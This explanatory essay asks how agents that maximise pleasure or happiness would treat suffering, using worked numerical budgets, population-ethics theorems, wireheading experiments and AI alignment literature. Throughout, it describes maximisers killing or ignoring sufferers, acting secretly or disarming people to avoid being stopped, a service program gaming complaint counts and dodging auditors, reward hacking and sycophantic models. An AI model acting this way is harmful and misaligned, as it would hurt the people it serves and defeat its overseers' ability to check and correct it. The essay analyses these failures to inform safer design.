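# How an agent that maximises positive states would treat negative ones, and what that costs

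## What does it mean to maximise positive states?

An agent that maximises positive states chooses the action it expects to produce the most pleasure, happiness or other good feeling. The agent may be a person, a government that follows a utilitarian rule, or a computer program. Any such agent will encounter suffering, and how it responds, including whether it ignores the suffering, depends on the exact form of its objective.

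The theory behind most such objectives is hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines ethical hedonism as the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by writing that mankind is under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". He thought a pleasure's value depended only on its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are also of a higher quality than others. Bentham's version suits a maximiser better, because a maximiser needs a quantity to maximise.

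Hedonists use "pleasure" and "pain" broadly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that "pain" in this literature includes nausea, depression and itching. "Positive state" and "negative state" are plainer names for the same classes: experiences that feel good or bad to the person or animal who has them. Hedonists also distinguish how bad a pain is in itself from its effects. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself, but it may teach the victim to avoid dogs.

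### One scale, with a zero on it

Valence is a number for how good or bad a state is, above zero for positive states and below zero for negative ones. This assumes that ice cream, a good detective story, a burn and a bereavement can all be placed on one scale, which many philosophers doubt. Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no quality common to them. If pleasures have no common quality, they can't be added up, an argument known as the heterogeneity objection.

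According to Moen's reconstruction in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Bentham divided each experience into its particular feel and a reading on an inner "hedonometer", which converts every kind of input into a single level, much as a thermometer does with sunbeams and boiling water. Introspection counts against this. Someone who jams a finger feels one thing, pain in the finger, and not a neutral sensation plus a general drop in mood. Someone can also enjoy a chocolate bar while pinching themselves, and a single reading cannot show both the pleasure and the pain. Moen prefers the philosopher Shelly Kagan's comparison of pleasantness in experiences to loudness in sounds. A symphony and a bird's song have little in common, yet one can be louder than the other. The comparison preserves the idea of a single scale but provides no way to measure where an experience falls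 on it. It is also imperfect, because volume stops at silence, whereas valence continues below zero.

A rival tradition holds that no state is better than neutral. Schopenhauer, whose view Simon Knutsson discusses, thought pleasure was merely the absence of pain, a neutral state that feels good only by contrast. If that were right, there would be no positive states to maximise, and an agent could only reduce negative ones.

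People disagree widely about where to put the zero point, the level that separates positive from negative states. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that measures the good done by charities in units of wellbeing, collected survey estimates of this point on a scale from 0 to 10, which ranged from 0.56 to 6.05 and averaged 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording of the question. In the institute's own pilot surveys, people asked when life stops being worth living gave an average of 1.26, while people asked where satisfaction balances dissatisfaction gave an average of 5.30.

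The choice of zero point has large effects. If someone would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10, those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units with the zero point at 5, and 150 units with it at 2. For an agent that adds up positive and negative valence, the zero point doesn't affect which action ranks best as long as the same people exist whatever the agent does, because moving it shifts every total by the same amount. Once the agent's actions affect who is born or who dies, the zero point can decide the outcome. For an agent that counts only positive states, the zero point can affect the choice in either case, because a life at 4 out of 10 adds to the total if zero is at 2 and adds nothing if zero is at 5.

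### Six objectives

Let P be the sum of all positive valence, over every bearer and every moment, and let N be the total size of all negative valence, so that more suffering means a larger N. An agent could then maximise any of these:

- P alone, the positive-only objective. Negative states carry no weight.
- P − N, the net-total objective. A unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness.
- P − kN, with k greater than 1. Each unit of suffering counts k times.
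- −N alone. The agent minimises suffering and gives happiness no weight, as strict negative utilitarianism demands.
- N first, with P as a tie-break. The agent looks at happiness only when two options contain equally little suffering.
- (P − N) / n, the average per bearer, where n is the number of bearers.

A thought experiment in Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) illustrates the weight k. A button creates one mind in torture and two in bliss, with the torture and the bliss equally intense. An agent with the net-total objective presses it, because the total is 2 − 1 = 1. If suffering is weighted by k, the total is 2 − k, and the agent refuses when k exceeds 2. Tomasik finds it obvious that nobody should press. He also holds that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme torture, which no finite k can express, so his view puts the worst suffering under the "N first"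 rule.

A small example with invented numbers shows how far the six come apart. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Bearers | P | N | P − N | P − 3N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 | −80 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The positive-only agent picks A, which has the most happiness and also the most misery. The net-total agent picks B, but with k at 3 it picks C instead. D has the highest average per bearer, with a single very happy individual left. An agent that only minimises N has no preference between C, which has four contented bearers, and E, which is empty. The tie-break rule is there for this case and selects C.

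### Seven responses to a negative state

The objective ranks outcomes, but there is usually more than one way to reach a good one. Faced with a negative state, an agent has seven kinds of move open to it, all of them familiar from human life:

- Cure its cause: a dentist drains an abscess, and the toothache stops.
- Numb the experience: the patient takes codeine and keeps the abscess.
- Hide the signal: a manager forbids complaints, and the staff survey improves.
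- Remove the bearer: a doctor gives a lethal injection to a dying patient in agony.
- Prevent future bearers: a couple who carry the gene for a painful disease decide not to have children.
- Outweigh it: parents take a child to the funfair after a painful vaccination.
- Leave it alone: a friend lets a widower grieve.

A cure and a painkiller can look the same in terms of P and N for as long as the drug works. Hiding the signal leaves N unchanged and alters only the proxy, the measure used to track N (here the survey). Killing the bearer ends their N but also removes all their future P, and preventing a birth does the same for a life that has not begun. The funfair adds to P without changing N, so a net-total agent has a reason to provide it, while an agent that only minimises suffering does not. Leaving a state alone can reflect indifference or a judgement that the state is doing something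 useful.

### Whose states count

Universal hedonism counts the pleasure and pain of every being that can have them, while egoistic hedonism counts only one's own. Maximisers can be divided the same way. An agent that works to improve other beings' states need not have any feelings itself. An agent that maximises its own positive states cares about another's pain only as far as that pain affects it, and for such an agent "remove the bearer" would mean switching itself off.

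Whether a computer program can have positive states depends partly on what pleasure is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents (programs that add memory and planning to a language model) probably have no pleasure if it is a felt quality, but might if it is an attitude, such as wanting the experience one is having. Some researchers study functional welfare instead of waiting for an answer. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the welfare-like dispositions and behaviours of a model that vary with its representation of how well it is doing at its goals. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

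Language models also have a counterpart to the zero point between positive and negative states. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) scores their interactions for wellbeing, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. Legal and compliance work scores just above zero, at +0.13, and nonsensical input just below, at −0.04. The scores measure how models behave, and the center says that today's systems are not necessarily conscious.

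### Wireheading, reward and pleasure

An agent can also raise its score without improving anything the score was meant to measure. When it does this by directly increasing its own reward signal, it is wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of any flaw in a badly specified reward. For example, a game-playing program that exploits a bug for extra points is reward hacking, but it is only wireheading if it writes a higher number into its own score counter.

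The word "wireheading" comes from experiments with real wires. The psychologist James Olds arrived at McGill University in 1953, and Peter Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to implant electrodes in rats' brains. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. One electrode missed its target in the midbrain. The experimenter gave that rat a mild current whenever it went to a certain corner of its box, and it kept going back. The experimenters then starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway along the right one. The rat ran to the halfway point and stopped without reaching the food. The first rat given a lever that controlled the current pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, the rat pressed about seven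 more times and went to sleep.

Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes later experiments in which rats preferred electrical stimulation to food to the point of starvation. When the wires were placed elsewhere, the animals went to great lengths to avoid the lever. Drug addiction is the usual human comparison. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports learning agents that wireheaded even when the reward signal had a ceiling.

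Whether an act is wireheading depends on whose states the objective is about. A program designed to make people happy fails when it tampers with its own readings of their happiness, but an egoistic hedonist who plugs an electrode into their own brain has arguably done what a hedonist should do, provided that the electrode delivers pleasure.

Olds first took the lever pressing as a sign that the current felt good. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* recounts that later work interpreted it as "wanting", a drive to seek the stimulus, which can occur without "liking", the enjoyment of it. Researchers measure liking separately, for example by watching a rat's tongue and face as sugar water enters its mouth, and destroying dopamine neurons does not weaken that reaction. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* cites 30 years of animal studies and 15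 years of confirmation in humans as evidence that wanting and liking are separate. So the animals that gave wireheading its name may have wanted the current intensely but enjoyed it much less.

The gap is wider in a machine. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to make some actions more likely and others less. It is not pleasure, and a large reward is no evidence that anything feels good. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that the number lacks even a natural zero. Add the same constant to every reward, and the best actions remain the best, by the same margins. A program that gets 1 for success and 0 for failure will learn the same behaviour as one that gets 0 and −1, though the first seems to live on treats and the second on punishments. (The equivalence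 breaks down if the agent can cut its own run short: at −1 per step it has a reason to stop early, and at +1 a reason to carry on.)

Daswani and Leike stipulate that "pleasure" means reward, and do not address conscious experience. They define happiness differently, as the amount by which things turn out better than the agent expected: r + γV(new) − V(old). Here r is the reward just received, V(old) and V(new) are the agent's estimates of the rewards still to come before and after the latest step, and γ is a discount on the future. By this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however much reward it collects.

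## When would such an agent remove negative states, and when would it ignore them?

A maximiser with limited resources puts each unit where it adds most to the score. Relieving suffering is one use among many, so the agent puts resources into it only until the next unit would add more elsewhere.

Suppose a response to one person's suffering uses c units of resources, removes s units of suffering and adds h units of happiness. If the agent weights suffering by k, the response yields (ks + h) / c units of value per unit of resources. Let y be the happiness the agent could produce per unit of resources elsewhere, for example by creating new happy minds. The agent ignores the suffering when y exceeds (ks + h) / c for every available response. Severity affects this choice only through s, so the agent may relieve an itch rather than an agony if the itch takes far fewer resources to relieve.

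### A budget of 100

Ten people are at −3, and an agent has 100 units to spend. The numbers are invented. Each valence covers the rest of a life, so someone having a bad year with good decades ahead is not at −3. The agent can:

- cure a person for 5 units, which brings them to +1
- numb a person for 1 unit, which brings them to 0
- kill a person painlessly for 0.5 units
- create a blissful mind at +2 for 1 unit, so that y is 2

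The agent puts any units it doesn't use on the ten people into creating new minds. Under the net-total objective, P − N, killing the ten gives the highest total. It uses 5 units and leaves 95 for new minds, which gives 190. Numbing them uses 10 units and gives 180. Ignoring them gives 200 − 30 = 170. Curing them uses 50 units and gives the lowest total, 10 + 100 = 110.

Per unit spent, killing yields 6 points, numbing 3, creating new minds 2 and curing 0.8. These ratios are a little misleading because the agent can't both kill and cure the same person. Curing leaves the score one point higher than killing does but uses 4.5 more units, so each extra unit adds only 0.22 points. The agent therefore cures people when new minds yield less than 0.22 points per unit, kills them when the yield is between 0.22 and 6, and ignores them when it is above 6. If killing is impossible, the agent cures people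 when the yield is below 0.25, numbs them when it is between 0.25 and 3, and ignores them when it is above 3.

At a yield of 10, ignoring scores highest, at 970, against 950 for killing, 900 for numbing and 510 for curing. With a weight of k on suffering, ignoring scores 1000 − 30k and killing still scores 950, so killing overtakes ignoring once k passes about 1.67. No weight makes the agent prefer curing. Killing and curing both bring N to zero, so changing k doesn't affect either score, and killing stays ahead.

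Yields above 10 may be possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways in which artificial minds, if they have experiences, could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. They might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and their designers could leave out boredom and satiety, which limit human pleasures. In one illustration, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

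In the worked budget, the ten people also keep whatever they live on. If the agent can take those resources, happy people are at risk too. With y at 2, killing someone at +1 and recovering u units gains 2(u − 0.5) and loses 1, so the total rises whenever u is more than 1. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that simple utilitarianism implies people should hand everything over to more efficient minds and die out once people are of no further use, though they don't recommend this. The limiting case of such efficiency is hedonium, matter arranged to give the most pleasure per unit of energy.

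### The same budget under other objectives

The table repeats the example for the objectives defined earlier, plus a second kind of average and a critical-level objective. The critical-level objective subtracts a fixed amount, here 1, from each bearer's valence before adding up. Every new mind counts as one bearer. The scores are for y = 2, and the last column gives the agent's choice at y = 10.

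| Objective | Cure | Numb | Kill | Ignore | Choice at y = 2 | Choice at y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 110 | 180 | 190 | 200 | ignore | ignore |
| P − N | 110 | 180 | 190 | 170 | kill | ignore |
| P − 3N | 110 | 180 | 190 | 110 | kill | kill |
| −N alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | any but ignore | any but ignore |
| N first, then P | 110 | 180 | 190 | ruled out | kill | kill |
| Average of the living | 1.83 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.55 | kill | kill |
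| Average of all who ever live | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 | cure | kill |
| Critical level of 1 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 60 | kill | ignore |

The positive-only agent ignores the ten people in pain because ending pain does not in itself add to P. Numbing or killing them is therefore worth zero to it. A cure is worth 1 because the cured person ends up happy, which comes to 0.2 per unit spent. So the agent leaves people in pain as long as creating new minds yields more than 0.2 per unit.

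The agent that only minimises N values curing a patient and killing them equally, since both end the suffering. Small practical differences then determine which it chooses, and they mostly favour killing. With a budget of 5 units, killing ends all the suffering, numbing ends half of it, and curing ends a tenth. Killing also rules out a relapse, which is possible after a cure. On a larger scale, the same reasoning leads to the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism.

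Killing someone below the average raises the average, which then puts new people below it. Take ten people at levels 1 to 10, all of them happy. The average is 5.5, and killing the five below it raises it to 8. Killing the two who are now below 8 raises it to 9, and the process ends with one survivor at 10. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects related failures. In an example taken from Roman Yampolskiy, an agent told to make all people happy kills everyone, because "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are none. In one of the paper's own examples, the agent carries out a genocide without the survivors knowing, until the few people left all flourish.

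Philosophers usually average over everyone who is ever born. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that the field compares whole histories of the world, so killing a person doesn't remove them from the average. If the ten people's lives so far come to zero overall, killing them leaves ten lives at 0 in the average, and the cure wins by 1.83 to 1.81. This average is the only objective in the table that chooses the cure outright, and at a yield of 10 it chooses killing as well. A programmer who averages over the people currently in a database gets the more dangerous version, in which killing people removes them from the average.

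### Suffering as a means

A net-total agent causes suffering when the resulting happiness outweighs it and no gentler method scores higher. Suppose the agent can build workers to gather resources, and each unit of resources produces y happiness. A miserable worker, at −3, takes 1 unit to build and gathers 3. A contented worker, at 0, takes 1 unit to build and gathers 2. If y is 2 and suffering has a weight, k, of 1, the miserable worker adds 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 to the score and the contented one adds 2, so the agent builds contented workers. If y is 10, the miserable worker adds 17 and the contented one adds 10, so it builds miserable workers. In general, it builds miserable workers when y is greater than 3k. The positive-only agent builds them at any positive y, because it doesn't count the −3.

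Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is the classic case. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose, so an agent that maximises the net total sacrifices everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom cite Derek Parfit's observation that a large enough population has the same effect, even if no life in it is millions of times better than ours.

An agent that minimises suffering may also cause it. If its objective is −N, it will torture one person to spare two others the same torture.

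Maximising an average can favour creating new suffering even when nothing else improves. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, quotes Parfit's "Hell Three", a world where most lives are much worse than nothing and sadistic tyrants promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. If a hundred people are at −10 and have a hundred children at −9, the average rises from −10 to −9.5, while total suffering almost doubles, from 1000 to 1900. Both averages in the table have this problem, since neither needs anyone to die in order to rise this way.

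### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

An agent that can kill people and create minds is choosing how many beings will exist to have positive or negative states. Philosophers who work on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, have found problems with every simple way of making that choice.

Ranking populations by their net total leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. In the example Sakamoto (2025) gives in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, ten people at 10 have a total of 100, and 101 people at 1 have a total of 101.

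Maximising average welfare avoids this but leads to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Sakamoto's example again starts with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at +1 lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

Critical-level objectives have the same fault. With a critical level of 5, adding a hundred people at +1 lowers the total by 400 points, while adding one person at −300 lowers it by 305, so the agent would rather add the person in agony. Greaves points out that raising the critical level makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse, but a low level allows something very close to the Repugnant Conclusion. This is because a huge population just above the level still scores higher than any happy one.

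Compromises between total and average welfare can also rank adding a person with negative welfare above adding people with positive welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. Arrhenius tests this on a population of one person at 100, with each further person adding 0.9 times as much weight as the one before. Adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

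The name "sadistic" somewhat overstates the problem, because in each of these cases the agent counts both additions as losses and would rather add nobody. The conclusion matters when the agent has to choose between them, for instance when every plan creates some new minds as a side effect. A rule described by the philosopher Theodore Sider is worse, because it can lead the agent to add a terrible life even when it could add nobody. The rule gives less weight to each further happy life and, separately, to each further unhappy one. Arrhenius applies it to a world crowded with people suffering terrible illness and pain. The rule favours adding two more people, one with a life barely worth living and one who suffers like the rest, because the first happy life gets full weight and the latest terrible one gets almost none. Sider put the rule forward only as a counterexample.

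### Impossibility theorems

These failures are not due to a lack of ingenuity. Several theorems show that certain attractive conditions contradict one another, so no ranking of populations can meet them all. One of Arrhenius's theorems, which Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates, needs only four conditions. With numbers added, the proof goes like this:

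1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, of any size, with very low positive welfare. Suppose that ten people at 100 are such a population.
2. Raise the ten to 101 and add 990 people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the newcomers have positive welfare, so the outcome is no worse.
3. Share the welfare equally, so that all 1,000 people are at 2. The total is still 2,000 and the inequality has gone, so again the outcome is no worse.
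4. Raise everyone to 3, which is better.

So a thousand people at 3 are better than ten people at 100, which contradicts the first step. The same argument works if we start with ten billion people and add more newcomers.

Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 is stronger, because it does without the second step, which many philosophers reject. He shows that any complete ranking based only on welfare must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or an anti-egalitarian one (an unequal population can beat an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare), unless it breaks one of three principles:

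- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some worse-off people is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- Some number of very happy lives can make up for one life slightly below zero.

In the table, the net-total agent accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and the average and critical-level agents accept the Sadistic Conclusion. An agent that minimises N breaks the dominance principle because it is indifferent between any two populations without suffering. The "N first" agent rejects trade-offs against a life below zero. The positive-only agent also accepts the Sadistic Conclusion, but for a different reason. It would rather add a life with 10 units of pleasure and 50 of pain than one with 5 of pleasure and no pain.

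### Eckersley's argument about AI

Eckersley argues that designers of high-stakes systems should not give them an objective function that ranks every outcome against every other. If the function ranks populations, the impossibility theorems of population ethics apply, and the system will violate some strong moral intuition. The argument also covers existing bureaucracies, such as Britain's National Health Service, which weighs treatments by quality-adjusted life years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which puts a value on a statistical life. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

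He proposes building uncertainty into the objective. In one version, the system can treat two outcomes as incomparable, and then it might do nothing, ask a human or look for a clearly better option. At least two of the conditions in a cycle like the one above must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to "A is better than B". Any definite ranking violates at least one condition in a cycle of n steps, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four-step proof.

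Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when those others threaten a wide range of goals. He has no proof of either conjecture, but supports them with an analogy to totalitarian politics, which he thinks has often rested on moral certainty.

The simplest reply is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves notes that every theorem assumes that this conclusion or a close relative of it is false, so someone who accepts the conclusion and all those relatives escapes every theorem. The net total breaks none of the other conditions. Accepting only the original conclusion isn't enough, because Arrhenius (2011) proved a theorem from a weaker condition. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, think the intuition against the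 Repugnant Conclusion is a product of bias. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build a principle into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

Sakamoto proposes another ranking, which avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion. Its score adds a total with a ceiling to a kind of geometric mean, which is zero if anyone is at zero or below. Ten people at 100 have a geometric mean of 100, and adding an eleventh at 0 brings it down to 0. This score would be dangerous to give a maximiser. An agent that counts only the living would gain a great deal by getting rid of the last unhappy person, and when the total is near its ceiling, it would have little reason to help some of the unhappy unless it could deal with all of them. Sakamoto also proves that no ranking can avoid both conclusions if it meets some standard assumptions and lets large enough gains to everyone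 else make up for adding one person at zero. This holds for incomplete rankings too, so incomparability helps only if some of the conditions are left without a definite answer, as Eckersley allows.

Incomparability can also lead an agent to ignore serious harm. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, examines views with a range of critical levels, on which one population is better only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range, and higher at some. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4 and the world contains one person with welfare 20. The agent could torture that person, lowering their welfare to −100, and add 61 people at 2. The total would rise from 20 to 22 with the critical level at 0, but fall from 16 to −226 with the level at 4. The two worlds are incomparable, so the agent has no objection to the torture. Thornley,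 following John Broome, calls such neutrality "greedy", because adding enough middling lives can prevent any amount of harm from making the world worse overall.

A partial ranking also does not prevent the killing in the worked budget. At y = 2, if only the living count, killing ranks above the other three responses at every critical level from 0 to 1. An agent that is unsure which of those levels is right will therefore still kill the ten people.

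*Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Ord, shows that an agent that maximises expected moral value moves towards the choices of the total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even if it thinks those views unlikely. This happens because the stakes keep growing with the population on a total view, but stay small for large populations on an average view. Eckersley suggests that an agent should act only when one option is sufficiently likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule avoids the problem because it ignores the size of the stakes.

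Differences between objectives may also matter less in practice. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many averaging objectives converge with additive ones when the population the agent can't affect is large enough. If a billion distant people are at 1, adding someone raises the average only if they are above 1, so the average behaves like a critical level of 1. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics*, suggest that all the rival theories may lead to the same policy once the facts are known. But agreement is not always reassuring, since at y = 2 five of the eight objectives in the table lead the agent to kill.

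Aliman and Kester deny that the theorems apply to every possible objective. They would have the agent count the present mental states of the people judging the outcomes. Most people find the idea of a secret genocide horrifying, and that horror would lower the score of any plan that contained one. But the ranking then depends on who is asked. They accept this and give the example of a huge population with barely tolerable lives, which might find it repugnant to be replaced by a small, happy one. Their proposal also protects people only as far as those people can foresee what the agent will do and object to it.

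### What the budget leaves out

The worked budget assumes that each unit spent on new minds yields the same amount. In practice the best opportunities are usually used first, and Shulman and Bostrom expect further gains in speed to take more resources as technology reaches its limits. Suppose the first unit yields 10 and the yield falls steadily to zero at the hundredth. With a budget of 100, a net-total agent still kills the ten people and spends 95 units on new minds. With a budget of 150, it spends 100 on new minds and the other 50 on curing everyone, because spending more on new minds would yield nothing.

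If the yield doesn't fall, greater wealth alone doesn't change the agent's decision. With a million units and a yield of 10, curing the ten people lowers the total from 9,999,970 to 9,999,510. A strict maximiser still refuses, even though the loss is less than 0.005%. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for conflicts of this kind, in which humans get 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest. They estimate that it would be about 99.99% as good as the ideal from a total utilitarian view, and more than 90% as good from an ordinary human one. An agent has reason to accept such a deal if it might be wrong about its objective, or if it needs other people's cooperation.

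People also resist being killed. At y = 2, killing scores only 10 points more than numbing, so the advantage disappears if resistance doubles the cost of killing from 0.5 to 1. It also disappears if the ten people have a 5% chance of stopping the agent before it does anything, since stopping it would leave the score at −30. A weak agent therefore has good reason to leave people alive. But it also has reason to reduce their ability to resist, by acting secretly or disarming them first, as Eckersley's first conjecture predicts.

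The score puts no value on consent. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for each person the agent kills against their will. At y = 2, a penalty of just over 1 per person is enough to make it numb them instead. If killing and numbing without consent both carry heavy penalties, the agent still doesn't cure the ten people at this yield. It ignores them, which scores 170, against 110 for curing them. The penalty needed to prevent killing depends on the rest of the objective, so unlike a flat prohibition, it has to be recalculated when the objective changes. With k at 1, any penalty above 1.5 is enough whatever new minds yield, but with k at 3 it must exceed 4.5. The more the agent cares about suffering, the larger the penalty needed to stop it from killing those who suffer.

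Either rule works only if consent is meaningful. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be acceptable to engineer digital minds so that they reliably endorse the arrangements people have made for them, and compare this with genetically shaping a child's preferences. A maximiser that needs consent could also shape preferences, and would have fewer scruples about doing so. If it can change what people want for less than 4.5 units each, it would use fewer units persuading them to accept death than curing them.

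## How can the score rise while the negative states remain?

The agents in the worked budget acted on the true values of P and N. A real agent has only measurements of them, such as survey answers, facial expressions or a number on a reward channel, and it maximises whichever one its designer chose. That score can rise while people suffer as much as before. The score may be easier to improve than the state it measures, or the agent may be able to tamper with the signal or stop the penalties by switching itself off.

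### Smiles in place of happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would be rewarded when people were happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a powerful machine whose goal was to maximise smiles could fill all the space within its reach with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also cites an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine that has to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. Those people might be terrified and unable to show it.

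Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiations, meaning that the agent meets the literal terms of its goal in a way the designer never intended. Aliman and Kester list two more for the goal of making people happy: electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brain (Bostrom's example) and forced lobotomies for every man, woman and child (Yampolskiy's). These examples don't all leave suffering unchanged. Electrodes might deliver real pleasure, and a lobotomy might dull some distress along with much else. Paralysis is the clearest case of the score rising while N stays the same or grows.

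The obvious remedy is to put happiness itself into the objective. Bostrom, whom Petersen quotes, thinks this is very hard because programming languages have no basic term for happiness. A programmer must define it in other terms, and those in still others, until only mathematical operations and memory addresses are left. Philosophers haven't even agreed on a definition in ordinary words.

Petersen adds that much simpler goals have the same problem. An agent that maximises paperclips needs to know whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it could never hold paper. Giving it a sample clip and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because the agent still has to know which similarities matter. Similarly, if a designer supplies ten thousand photographs of happy people to show what happiness is, they are also photographs of smiles, and nothing in them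 shows which of the two the designer wanted.

A richer measure makes cheating harder. Aliman and Kester point to psychology's PERMA model, which divides well-being into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Someone with a paralysed face or an electrode in the brain would probably score badly on most of these. Petersen makes a similar suggestion about rewards. Evolution got animals to reproduce by rewarding eating, mating and several other things separately, and an agent with many separate signals might struggle to fake them all at once. But neither approach helps against an agent that can change who gets measured, as in the secret genocide, or one that can rewrite the final number after the signals are combined.

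A machine that maximises the output of a smile detector may understand that its designers wanted happiness, but that knowledge has no effect on the score. Some people expect a clever machine to avoid this problem because it would know what its designers meant, and Petersen defends a version of this view. He argues that nobody can write a complex final goal into a machine in advance, so the machine must learn it by fitting it together with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks this kind of reasoning gives ethics some influence over the goal, though he notes an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. Petersen's argument also concerns only goals too complex to write in, whereas the detector's output is a single number that a programmer can easily make the goal.

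### Fewer complaints, the same distress

Proxies can fail in much more ordinary ways. Suppose a company judges a customer service program by how many complaints it removes from its records. Many distressed users have complained, and the program has a budget of 20 units. Helping a user takes 10 units and succeeds half the time, and when it succeeds, the user withdraws the complaint. Discouraging a complaint, for example by putting the form behind six menus or telling the user that other people have it worse, takes 1 unit and succeeds 80% of the time.

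| Plan | Complaints removed | People cured |
|---|---|---|
| Help two users | 1 | 1 |
| Help one, discourage ten | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Discourage twenty | 16 | 0 |

The program discourages twenty users. Sixteen complaints disappear, on average, and nobody is any better off, whereas honest help would have cured one person.

Giving suffering more weight doesn't change this. If the company weights each complaint ten times as heavily, the plans score 10, 85 and 160, and their order stays the same. Reducing the resources needed to help works only in extreme cases, because an attempt to help would have to use less than 0.625 units to remove more complaints per unit than discouragement does.

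Even with a bigger budget, the program does not go on to help users once it has dealt with their complaints. If only ten users have complained, the program can silence all of them with about 12.5 units, since each takes 1.25 attempts on average. It has no reason to spend the remaining 7.5 units on helping them, because it cannot distinguish a user who has given up complaining from one who has recovered.

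The company could audit the program. Suppose an auditor checks one attempt in ten at random and adds a penalty of F complaints for each attempt at discouragement found. An attempt at discouragement then removes 0.8 − 0.1F complaints on average, while helping removes 0.05 per unit spent, so the program switches to helping when F is above 7.5. But the penalty also gives the program a reason to discourage people in ways an auditor won't recognise. A better check would be to telephone a random sample of all users, whether or not they have complained, because the sample would include silenced users. The program might then try to influence what people say on the telephone.

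Self-reports from language models have the same weakness. If a developer trains a model to stop expressing distress, its later silence is not evidence about whatever state was behind those expressions.

### Models trained to please

Companies already train language models on human approval, and the results resemble the complaints example. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and say which they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A model trained this way may become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to the quirks of their human evaluators without improving the responses.

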